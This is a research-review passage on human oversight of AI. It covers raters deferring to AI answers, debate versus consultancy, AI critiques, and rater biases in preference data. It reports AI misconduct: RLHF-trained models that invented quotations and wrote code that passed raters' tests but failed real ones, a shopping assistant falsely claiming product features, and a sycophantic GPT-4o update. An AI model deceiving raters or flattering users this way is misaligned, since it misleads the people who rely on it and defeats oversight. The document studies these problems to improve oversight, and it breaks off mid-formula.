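### What a reader needs to know

The German translation team published a completed Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for recording how a study collected its ratings. With or without such a form, a reader who wants to interpret or repeat a rating study needs to know:

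- how the researchers recruited, tested and trained the raters, how many they excluded and why, and how many outputs each person judged;
- the exact question, definitions, label names and examples, preferably as screenshots;
- whether raters saw outputs singly or together, in what order, and with what source text or AI help;
- what raters knew about where the outputs came from and how often the model was right, and the true share of wrong outputs in the study;
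- the time limit, the time raters actually took, and how the researchers counted unfinished and "unsure" answers;
- the full payment rule, including any bonus for accuracy or confidence;
- who set the reference answers, and whether they had seen the AI's verdict;
- every individual verdict, with an anonymous code for the rater, so that others can recalculate agreement and check whether a few people or a few questions produced the result.

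## Judging with an AI's answer or arguments in view

Raters in oversight research often see an AI's answer, and sometimes its arguments, before they settle on their own answer. This usually makes them more accurate, but people also become more accurate when they copy an answer that is usually right, so the improvement doesn't necessarily mean they can catch the AI's mistakes.

### The deference baseline

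If a model is right 75% of the time, a rater who always accepts its answer scores 75%, the deference baseline. Such a rater needs no knowledge or effort, and accepts every wrong answer. People who score 55% alone and 72% with the model have gained 17 percentage points, but they would have gained 20 by always accepting its answer.

Suppose each question has two possible answers, so that a rater who rejects the model's answer chooses the other one. Let *m* be the model's accuracy, *c* the share of its wrong answers that the rater rejects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the rater rejects. Then

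accuracy = m(1 − r) + (1 − m)c

This is higher than *m* only if

c / r > m / (1 − m)

Raters must reject wrong answers more than three times as often as right ones when the model is right 75% of the time, and more than nine times as often when it is right 90% of the time. The next table shows an invented rater who rejects 40% of wrong answers and 15% of right ones.

| Model's accuracy | Deference baseline | Rater's accuracy |
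|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 50% | 62.5% |
| 75% | 75% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 80.5% |

The rater is equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in all three rows. This rater appears to add 12.5 points in consultancy, where the AI is wrong half the time, but would lower the accuracy of a model that is right 90% of the time. Real raters would probably reject fewer answers if they knew the model was usually right, but they would also catch fewer mistakes.

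A protocol that falls slightly short of the baseline can still be useful. In the middle row, the model makes 25 mistakes per 100 answers, and the rater catches 10 of them but also rejects about 11 correct answers. That is worthwhile if missing a mistake does much more harm than rejecting a correct answer. But reporting only that people did better with the AI than without it doesn't show that they caught any of its mistakes.

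### Twenty minutes of research per question

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues tested whether AI-written guidance would help people check a model that was right 75% of the time. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork. Over several weeks, each person answered 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban.

For each question, participants first estimated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and revised their estimate. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received six questions to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

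Participants with the guidance were right 73% of the time, and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). After some 1,700 hours of research in total, participants were about as accurate as if they had accepted everything GPT-4 told them.

The researchers planned to recruit enough people to detect a gain of about 8 percentage points. The published averages and standard deviations allow a more precise estimate, which puts the effect of the guidance roughly between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 1. The guidance is therefore very unlikely to have helped people like these much on these 48 questions. In the first wave of 67 participants, those with guidance did slightly worse (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), but the second wave showed no such difference.

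One problem was the quality of the guidance. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, subject experts judged that only 39% of its research suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The figure rose only to 55% for suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority. Every set contained at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no way of knowing which. Recchia and colleagues also suspect that some participants worked through the list mechanically instead of thinking critically about the answer.

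The guidance did change how people reacted to GPT-4, but it didn't help them. People with guidance moved towards GPT-4's answer less than people without guidance when the answer was right, and by the same amount when it was wrong.

### Confidence that rises when the answer is wrong

Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. But their written explanations show that many took a failure to find contrary evidence as a sign that GPT-4 was correct. One person worked through every research suggestion on a medical question, found nothing that contradicted the answer, and concluded that it had to be right.

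Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Automation bias can make someone accept an answer without checking it, while confirmation bias can also distort how they check it. For example, a person who has read that some hearsay evidence is admissible in court may search for exceptions to the hearsay rule, find several, and never look for the reason that none applies.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds nothing wrong. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a search finds a contradiction 30% of the time when the answer is wrong and 5% of the time when it is right. Someone who finds nothing should then become about 80% confident, while someone who finds a contradiction should drop to 33%. Average confidence in the wrong answers should therefore fall from 75% to 66%. With any search, if people start with a realistic estimate and weigh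 the evidence correctly, their average confidence in wrong answers should not rise.

Participants seem to have overestimated how much their research supported GPT-4. Confirmation bias could explain this, but the web pages may also have been misleading on the points GPT-4 got wrong. Recchia and colleagues could have separated these explanations by having another group do the research without seeing GPT-4's answer. With only 12 wrong answers, a few unusual questions could also have had a large effect.

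Hiding the answer might not remove the bias in practice, because raters can often guess what the model would say. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether a powerful model is truthfully claiming to be aligned with human goals. That person may already be inclined to believe the model because it is so capable at everything else.

### Reading the case for both answers

A common remedy for confirmation bias is to make people consider the alternative. Recchia and colleagues tried this in their preliminary experiment with GPT-3.5, an older model. The 192 participants answered four questions each after a free conversation with the model, and half of them first read arguments it had written for both answers.

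People who only talked to the model did worse (69%) than the model alone (75%). Those who had read both arguments scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. In an extended version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues report that the arguments improved accuracy when the model was wrong, but they found no overall advantage. Reading both arguments may therefore have helped in the cases that matter most for oversight, but people still did no better than if they had always accepted the model's answer.

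Recchia and colleagues conclude that their two null results provide little evidence about scalable oversight in general. Both protocols were simple, all the questions had two options, and the participants were mostly lay people working on very difficult material. Experts might be less prone to the bias, and a debate over several rounds might help more than a single pair of arguments. However, they also know of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a leading model.

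### One adviser or two opponents

Debate has done better in comparisons with consultancy where researchers assign the answer the consultant argues for. Michael and colleagues ran the first such comparison with human judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They used hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, each reduced to two options. Debaters and consultants could read the story, but judges saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges could ask questions and decided when to stop. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, and GPT-4 took their place in some sessions.

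*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of question but only AI debaters. The AI wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive one. The researchers trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for their agreement with one another and the quality of their explanations.

Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Participants judged whether claims were true, both before and after three rounds of debate or consultancy with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

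| Judges and advisers | Without help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stories, human advisers (Michael and colleagues) | | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, AI advisers (same study) | | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, AI advisers (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI advisers (Rahman and colleagues) | 61–63% | 60% | 70% |

Debate scored about ten points higher in three of the four rows. In the remaining row, GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted the story less than half as often as the human debaters did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates was repeated. It was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when the AI consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

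Khan and colleagues probably got a better result from AI debaters because they put more effort into making the arguments persuasive. They also found, in tests that used only AI judges, that the judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive but less accurate when consultants were.

The comparison by Michael and colleagues was not fully controlled. They added consultancy and the AI debaters months after the human debates began, and the participants changed over that time. Judges also learned the correct answer after every session. Khan and colleagues randomised the positions of the answers and gave judges no feedback after training, which makes their result stronger evidence for debate.

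### What the opponent contributes

In the story experiments, opponents helped judges mainly by supplying evidence. Michael and colleagues read the sessions in which judges had chosen the wrong answer. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge never got a crucial piece of evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A dishonest debater can't hide a passage so easily, because the opponent can quote it. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater had not used important evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

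Debate helps less when the judge needs something other than a quotation. It raised accuracy by 28 points over unaided judges in the study by Khan and colleagues, but by only 7 points on the COVID-19 claims, where judges started with their own beliefs and a quotation might not settle the question. In the earlier experiments by Parrish and colleagues, judges could search the story themselves, and adding arguments to the quotations did not measurably improve accuracy. Khan and colleagues say that their result depends on verified quotations. Without them, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to tell.

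In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who read a finished transcript. If this holds elsewhere, researchers could save a lot of money by having many people judge the same recorded debate.

### How much of debate's advantage comes from the assigned answers

The consultants in all three studies were wrong about half the time because the researchers made them so. The figures published by Rahman and colleagues show how much this matters. They imply that judges ended up agreeing with the consultant in about 84% of sessions when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. For a consultant that is right a share *m* of the time, judges who reacted in the same way would score

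0.84m + 0.37(1 − m)

If the consultant were right 75% of the time, judges' accuracy with consultancy would be about 72%, slightly better than the 70% they achieved with debate. Judges who simply accepted the consultant's answer would score 75%. This estimate is rough because people may react differently to an adviser they expect to be reliable, but it shows that debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy could disappear even if the consultant were right only moderately often. Researchers could test this directly by having GPT-4o argue for the answer it would choose and comparing judges' accuracy with their accuracy under debate on the same claims.

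Debate may still be safer for a judge who has no idea how reliable the adviser is. In 140 consultancy sessions, the judge was right at first and the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and about half of these judges changed their minds. In Rahman and colleagues' data, judges gave way in roughly 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, although the researchers write that disagreement from a consultant often makes people resist. Among judges with mainstream views, 23% of consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 9% of debates. Sceptical judges also scored about 5 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance.

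Judges' confidence was a useful guide to their accuracy in some of these experiments. In the debates without questions, Khan and colleagues discarded verdicts given with less than 75% confidence. This left 65% of the verdicts, and 94% of those were right. An overseer could accept the confident verdicts and send the rest to somebody else. This would have worked badly on the COVID-19 claims. Rahman and colleagues measured the average squared gap between judges' stated confidence and the outcome, where always claiming 50% confidence gives 0.25 and lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after a consultancy they did worse than if they had always claimed 50%. Some judges may not have meant their confidence as a probability, because the scale for confidence in a true-or-false verdict started at 0 instead of 50.

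### Critiques from an AI

An AI critic has a narrower role than a debater because it only points out possible faults. In the summarisation experiments by Saunders and colleagues, one summary said a story was set in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique pointed out that the story was set in the video game Minecraft. People who could see such critiques listed about 50% more faults than people who couldn't. They also found faults that a writer had planted to mislead readers about 50% more often.

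Most of the extra faults came from the model's critiques. People only had to decide whether the model was right, which is often easier than finding a fault themselves. For example, someone who has read the story can confirm in seconds that it mentions Minecraft.

A count of faults doesn't show whether the final verdicts improved, because a critic can also raise false alarms. The model that Saunders and colleagues trained had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect, although it could separately estimate whether there was anything to criticise. Suppose a critic finds a real fault in 80% of faulty outputs and invents one in 20% of sound outputs. If half of 100 outputs are faulty, it raises 40 real alarms and 10 false ones. If only 5 are faulty, it raises 4 real alarms and 19 false ones, so a rater who trusted it completely would reject far more good outputs than bad ones.

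McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to critique computer code. The models caught more bugs than the contractors OpenAI paid to review code, but they also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones.

This is one of the clearer cases of people adding something to an AI's work. The critic was good at finding possible bugs, and the contractors could check each report against the code. The result is weaker evidence about critiques that raters can't check. If a critic reports that a proof misuses a theorem, a layperson has to trust either the critic or the proof.

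McAleese and colleagues also found that people preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring mistake. That comparison is less informative, since people may prefer a critique because it sounds thorough. A model's critique can also leave out faults that the model can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong, and found no clear sign that the gap between the two abilities was smaller in larger models.

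### Experts and planted errors

Dong and colleagues planted errors in the AI's scores in their EduPanel study, whereas researchers usually have to wait for a critic or consultant to make a mistake before they can see how people react to a wrong answer. In the study, 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They worked without the AI in the first round. In the second, they saw the AI's score and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could change their own score. The researchers had told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but had not told them that some scores were false.

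The analysis covers 26 planted errors, each at least two points away from the AI's original score. The experts disagreed with a planted score 44% of the time and with a correct one 10% of the time. They caught 29% of the errors off by two points and 55% of those off by four. They noticed undeserved praise somewhat more often (51%) than undeserved criticism (40%).

The formula for the deference baseline implies that overruling the AI whenever an expert disagreed would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 81% of the time, because 44 is only 4.4 times 10. This calculation treats each score as either right or wrong and assumes that the expert's replacement is always right, so the real threshold is probably lower. With a more accurate AI, it would make more sense to treat an expert's disagreement as a reason to check the score again.

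The experts seldom changed their minds because of the AI. They revised 21% of their scores when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Only about a sixth of the revisions after planted errors moved towards the false score, so this happened in roughly 11 out of 312 ratings. Committing to a score before seeing the AI's may have protected them. Most participants in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues also started with their own estimate, but they knew much less about the subject and had little reason to defend it.

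The experts' average error on the scores that the researchers had not altered fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's assessment. But the reference scores came from the adjudicator who had seen the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' blind scores instead, the improvement shrank from 0.14 to between 0.05 and 0.10. They also had no group that rated the videos twice without the AI, so some of the improvement may have come from a second look.

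The experts agreed with one another more in the second round, with Krippendorff's alpha rising from 0.38 to 0.50. Dong and colleagues consider this independent evidence that the AI helped. It is rather weak evidence, because people who move towards the same AI score will agree more even if that score is wrong.

The planted errors were also easier to verify than many real ones, because the researchers left out any that an expert couldn't check from the video alone. The narration in one biology video had a real error, placing the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI detected the error. If the AI had instead praised the explanation, the experts would probably have agreed.

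### Rejecting good advice

People can also fall short of the deference baseline because they trust the AI too little. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether written accounts of events such as car accidents were true. Each account came with a verdict and a confidence level from a fictitious lie detector, which the researchers set to be right either 54% or 89% of the time.

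Loconte and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen true account received a higher truthfulness score than a randomly chosen lie. The more accurate of the two AI lie detectors scored the true account higher 90% of the time on its own, but people who could see its verdicts did so only 76% of the time. People who could see the less accurate detector's verdicts did so 57% of the time, which was not significantly better than that detector's own 54%.

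Participants were especially reluctant to accept that somebody had lied. When the detector classified an account as a lie, their ratings were further from its verdict the more confident it was. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, since a person who stays near the middle of the scale will always be furthest from the most confident verdicts. But the gap did not grow with the detector's confidence when it classified an account as truthful. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people assume honesty by default and feel that a false accusation has negative social consequences. People who thought they were better than the detector also departed further from its verdicts.

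A rater who checks AI outputs might be similarly reluctant to reject work that looks competent, although the experiment did not involve judging AI outputs. The result also shows why overall accuracy is hard to interpret by itself. Two groups can both be slightly less accurate than the model, one because it accepts nearly all the model's mistakes and the other because it overrules the model too often. Warning raters that the AI can be wrong might help the first group but harm the second.

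### The wider evidence on people working with AI

Most of these results fit a pattern from research outside AI oversight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the 106 experiments mentioned earlier, in which combinations gained when the person was better than the AI and lost when the AI was better. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The second difference was −0.23 in Hedges' *g*, which is the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a small correction for sample size.

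The experiments dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI, such as systems that classify images. Recchia and colleagues point out that the overall loss was not significant among the experiments from 2022 and 2023 alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 420 papers, almost all of them new. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure uses only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments didn't measure how well the AI did alone. Those experiments therefore can't show whether people beat the deference baseline.

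Comparing the combination with the better of the two also biases the result slightly against the combination. If a person and an AI are equally good, one will score higher by luck, and the researchers compare the combination with that higher score. With 50 independent results for each, this would produce an apparent loss of about 0.08 even if the combination were as good as either alone. That is too small to explain the whole result.

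A more serious limitation is that the experiments differed greatly in their tasks, participants and measures, so the average can't predict how a particular oversight protocol will perform. AI agents also selected the papers and extracted the numbers for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work.

Vaccaro and colleagues found smaller losses when the person and the AI did different parts of a task. The code reviewers who filtered an AI's bug reports worked somewhat like this, and so did the Google DeepMind fact-checkers who saw only the quotations an AI had selected. The association doesn't prove that dividing the work helps, because researchers may choose tasks that are easy to divide. They could test whether it helps by randomly assigning raters either to judge a whole answer with the AI's verdict in view or to check only the claims they can verify.

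## Approval without correctness, and training on ratings

When raters are swayed by how an answer sounds, training a model on their ratings can raise approval while correctness stays the same.

### What raters reward besides correctness

Much of the early evidence comes from two 2023 studies of models that are now several generations old. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, generated outputs that varied in assertiveness and complexity, then asked people to score them and mark their errors. People preferred the more assertive outputs, and their overall scores gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency. Assertiveness also distorted which errors people marked, so asking about errors directly did not remove the bias.

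Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied whether people prefer replies that agree with the user. A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear instead of correcting them. The researchers took pairs of replies that people had compared, had a language model describe each pair on 23 features, and estimated how each feature was related to the chance that people preferred a reply, holding the other features constant. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. This is a correlation in existing data, not the result of an experiment that varied only agreeableness, so agreeable replies may also have been better in ways that the 23 features missed.

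Length can also earn approval. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a model learned from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and began to write longer but worse replies. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained predictors of human ratings on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons from Anthropic. The correlation between a reply's length and its predicted rating was 0.16, so length accounted for less than 3% of the variation in predicted ratings. When Wu swapped half of the labels at random, which removes all information about what people prefer, the correlation was still 0.15, so some of this small effect may come from the predictor rather than the raters.

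### Agreement in three preference datasets

A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. They applied the grader to three datasets of comparisons, produced by crowd workers playing the part of the user (HH-RLHF), visitors to a public website (Chatbot Arena) and annotators from five countries (Community Alignment).

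| Dataset | Preferred reply agrees more | Both agree equally | Preferred reply agrees less |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people preferred the more agreeable reply 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference is modest and often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the theory that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter.

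The results for Chatbot Arena are less reassuring. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable reply won 23.4 percentage points more often than it lost. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.2 points. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was only 3.4 points in HH-RLHF, and raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable reply. Higher stakes doubled the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena but nearly eliminated it in HH-RLHF.

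The grader's verdicts matched the majority of three of the researchers on 92% of 299 examples, which is good, but it may still have mislabelled some claims. A bigger limitation is that the comparison doesn't control for other qualities. In Chatbot Arena, the two replies usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also write better.

### Raters who don't notice that their choice has changed

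Developers who collect preferences assume that raters have a stable view to report. In March 2026, Wu tested this with a method that psychologists had used with photographs of faces. The psychologists asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, secretly handed them the other photograph, and asked them to explain their choice. Most people didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they hadn't made.

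Wu recruited 50 people online, and each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from HH-RLHF. After half of the comparisons, Wu showed them the reply they had chosen on a new page and asked for a reason, but in four of these cases the page showed the reply they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of how Lucifer came to be linked with the planet Venus. The page then showed the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

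The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the written reason explicitly said that the displayed reply was the wrong one. Eleven participants objected at least once, and another nine never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. Someone who suspects a software fault in a paid task may carry on without objecting.

The experiment mainly shows that a rater's written reason is weak evidence of why they chose a reply. A developer who reads these reasons to check label quality could find them sensible even when the rater is defending a reply they didn't choose. The result doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because the swaps came after participants had chosen, and ordinary rating software doesn't swap replies.

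It also suggests that many of the preferences were weak. Wu's participants also matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. If raters err independently and every pair is equally hard, that rate implies that each rater picks the generally preferred reply about 67% of the time. Showing people the same pair again a week later, with the sides reversed, would test more directly whether their preferences are stable.

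Wu then tested the effect of unreliable labels by randomly swapping some of the labels in the training data. With 10% swapped, the predictor's accuracy on untouched comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points. But the average difference between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when Wu swapped 16% of labels for one predictor and 33% for a larger one. Wu considers this a loss of signal that the usual accuracy check does not detect.

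That interpretation is too pessimistic, because a good predictor should become less confident when its labels are noisier. For example, if 90% of people prefer one reply to another and 16% of the labels are swapped at random, only about 77% of the labels will favour the preferred reply. The log-odds fall by nearly half, from 2.2 to 1.2, but the preferred reply still ranks first.

Wu found much worse damage after reversing every label in the 30% of pairs on which the predictor's scores were closest. This is a harsher test than ordinary uncertainty, since an unsure rater would still choose the better reply about half the time. It is a better model of a shared bias, such as always choosing the more confident of two similar replies.

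### Training that raised approval but not correctness

Wen and colleagues tested whether training on ratings makes a model more convincing without making it more correct. They trained two small models with RLHF, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then judged outputs produced before and after this training, using 250 questions for each task.

For the reading task, they tried two predictors of human ratings. The task-specific one predicted people's verdicts on arguments about stories, using data from the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues, and the general one predicted votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a predictor, so for programming they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the dataset. In a pilot study, raters had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. The correlation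 between this reward and raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between different raters' verdicts (0.63).

The raters were fairly skilled. The 35 readers were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and had three minutes per question. The ten programmers were students with Python experience. They had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote.

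| | Reading, task-specific predictor | Reading, general predictor | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions the model failed can't explain the increase.

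With the task-specific predictor, readers were wrong 58.5% of the time on two-option questions, which is worse than chance. Approval rose only modestly overall, but if about half of the answers were correct both before and after training, the approval and error figures imply that readers accepted about 22 percentage points more of the wrong answers and about 10 points fewer of the right ones.

The error rate rose for more than 70% of the readers and nine of the ten programmers, so a few gullible raters can't explain the result. Raters also made no less effort, since readers used their full three minutes in both conditions and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded the model for being correct, its correctness improved and its wrong outputs misled people far less often. The flawed reward therefore seems to have caused the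 problem, rather than the training method in general.

### How the trained models misled people

In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did it more convincingly. On a question about the effects of redirecting money to open-access journals, the untrained model defended the wrong answer in general terms, while the trained model supported the same answer with invented quotations full of figures about the British, American and Australian economies. One rater wrote that these statistics showed the answer was correct. The trained model also contradicted itself less, and its reasoning errors were harder to spot.

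In the programming task, the trained model's faulty programs often passed every test the raters wrote. In one example, its program passed all of the raters' tests but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. The untrained model's mistake was in a short separate function, where raters could find it easily. The trained model used nested loops that were harder to follow, so raters had to rely on the kind of simple test it had learned to pass.

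### The dispute over the training setup

Wen and colleagues presented their method as a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, an article in the blog track of the machine-learning conference ICLR. They inspected the code and found that both the models and the predictors lacked information they needed.

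| Setup | Alleged faults |
|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific predictor | The predictor never saw the story, either while learning from human verdicts or while scoring the model. The model saw only the start of the story. |
| Reading, general predictor | The predictor didn't see the story while scoring the model. The model saw only the start of the story. |
| Programming | The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. |

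The training code kept fewer than 500 of a typical story's 5,000 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to settle the questions. A model can hardly learn to be right without that information, and a predictor that hasn't seen the story can only reward arguments that sound good. When Chandna and colleagues trained a model with this code, it gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

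They re-ran one of the three setups, the reading task with the general predictor, and measured correctness without human raters. With the original code, the predicted rating rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then gave both the model and the predictor the full story, switched to a newer model that could read longer texts, and had it reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

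When Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model and the new instructions but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance and no longer fell as the predicted rating rose. The original decline therefore also depended on the older model or its instructions, so this test doesn't support their claim that the missing text was the only cause.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately, because people with little time can't check a long text either. Wen added that judges in the debate experiment by Khan and colleagues hadn't seen the whole story. Chandna and colleagues objected that those judges had other help, including software that verified quotations, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction. The comparison with hurried people is also imperfect, since the readers in Wen and colleagues' study could at least search the passage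 for a quotation.

The criticism seriously weakens the claim that standard RLHF produces this effect, at least for the reading task. The evidence against the claim is weaker for programming. Chandna and colleagues didn't re-run that setup, and they would be somewhat surprised if the faults they found explained most of the effect. But the programming setup was further from ordinary RLHF, because the reward came from two tests rather than a predictor trained on human ratings.

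The dispute over what produced the arguments doesn't change the raters' verdicts. Experienced readers with the passage in front of them accepted over 40% of the wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% to 70% afterwards. The new run can't show whether better training would lower these rates, because nobody judged its outputs. If people still accepted 70% of wrong answers, a rise in accuracy from 50% to 72% would reduce the number of accepted errors per 100 answers from 35 to about 20, but raters would be no better at catching the errors that remained.

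### A sales assistant that had the facts

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of missing information by controlling exactly what the model was told. An AI shopping assistant answered a customer who wanted a particular feature, such as 5G support. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, told it that the product lacked the feature, or left the matter open. They compared an ordinary version of Llama-3-8b with one tuned with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction.

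| What the assistant's information said | Claimed the feature was present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

A customer would learn much less from the trained assistant. If the three situations were equally common, the assistant's information would have supported 73% of its positive claims before training and 39% afterwards. The trained model was less likely to report the facts, although estimates of its internal beliefs suggest that these hadn't become less accurate.

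The experiment is strong evidence that rewarding immediate satisfaction can teach a model to give false assurances, but its design created an unusually large incentive to do so. Liang and colleagues chose the cheapest product because a customer would be happiest to hear that it had the feature. If customers had rated the model after using the product, false claims would have pleased them much less reliably.

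### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A similar problem appeared in a widely used product in late April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

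The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

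Before the release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they hadn't specifically identified sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy either. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

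OpenAI said it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good;
- give more weight to experts' hands-on testing;
- sometimes offer new versions first to volunteers who want to give feedback.

The episode matters because it involved real users and a commercial training process, so the objections to the reading experiment don't apply. But it is weaker evidence about causes, because OpenAI changed several things at once, published no figures, and called its explanation an early assessment. OpenAI also didn't say how often expert testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be fine. If they have doubts about half of all updates, their doubts about this one were only weak evidence of a problem.

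The ratings also differed from those in most oversight research. Users rated a single reply by clicking a button, usually without comparing it with another or checking it against anything. Someone may at first like a reply that encourages them to quit their job, but the rating doesn't record what they think of it a month later.

### When training amplifies agreement

Even a small preference for agreement among raters could have a large effect after training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. They start from an idealised version of RLHF, in which training changes the probability of each reply as follows:

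new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × predicted rating)

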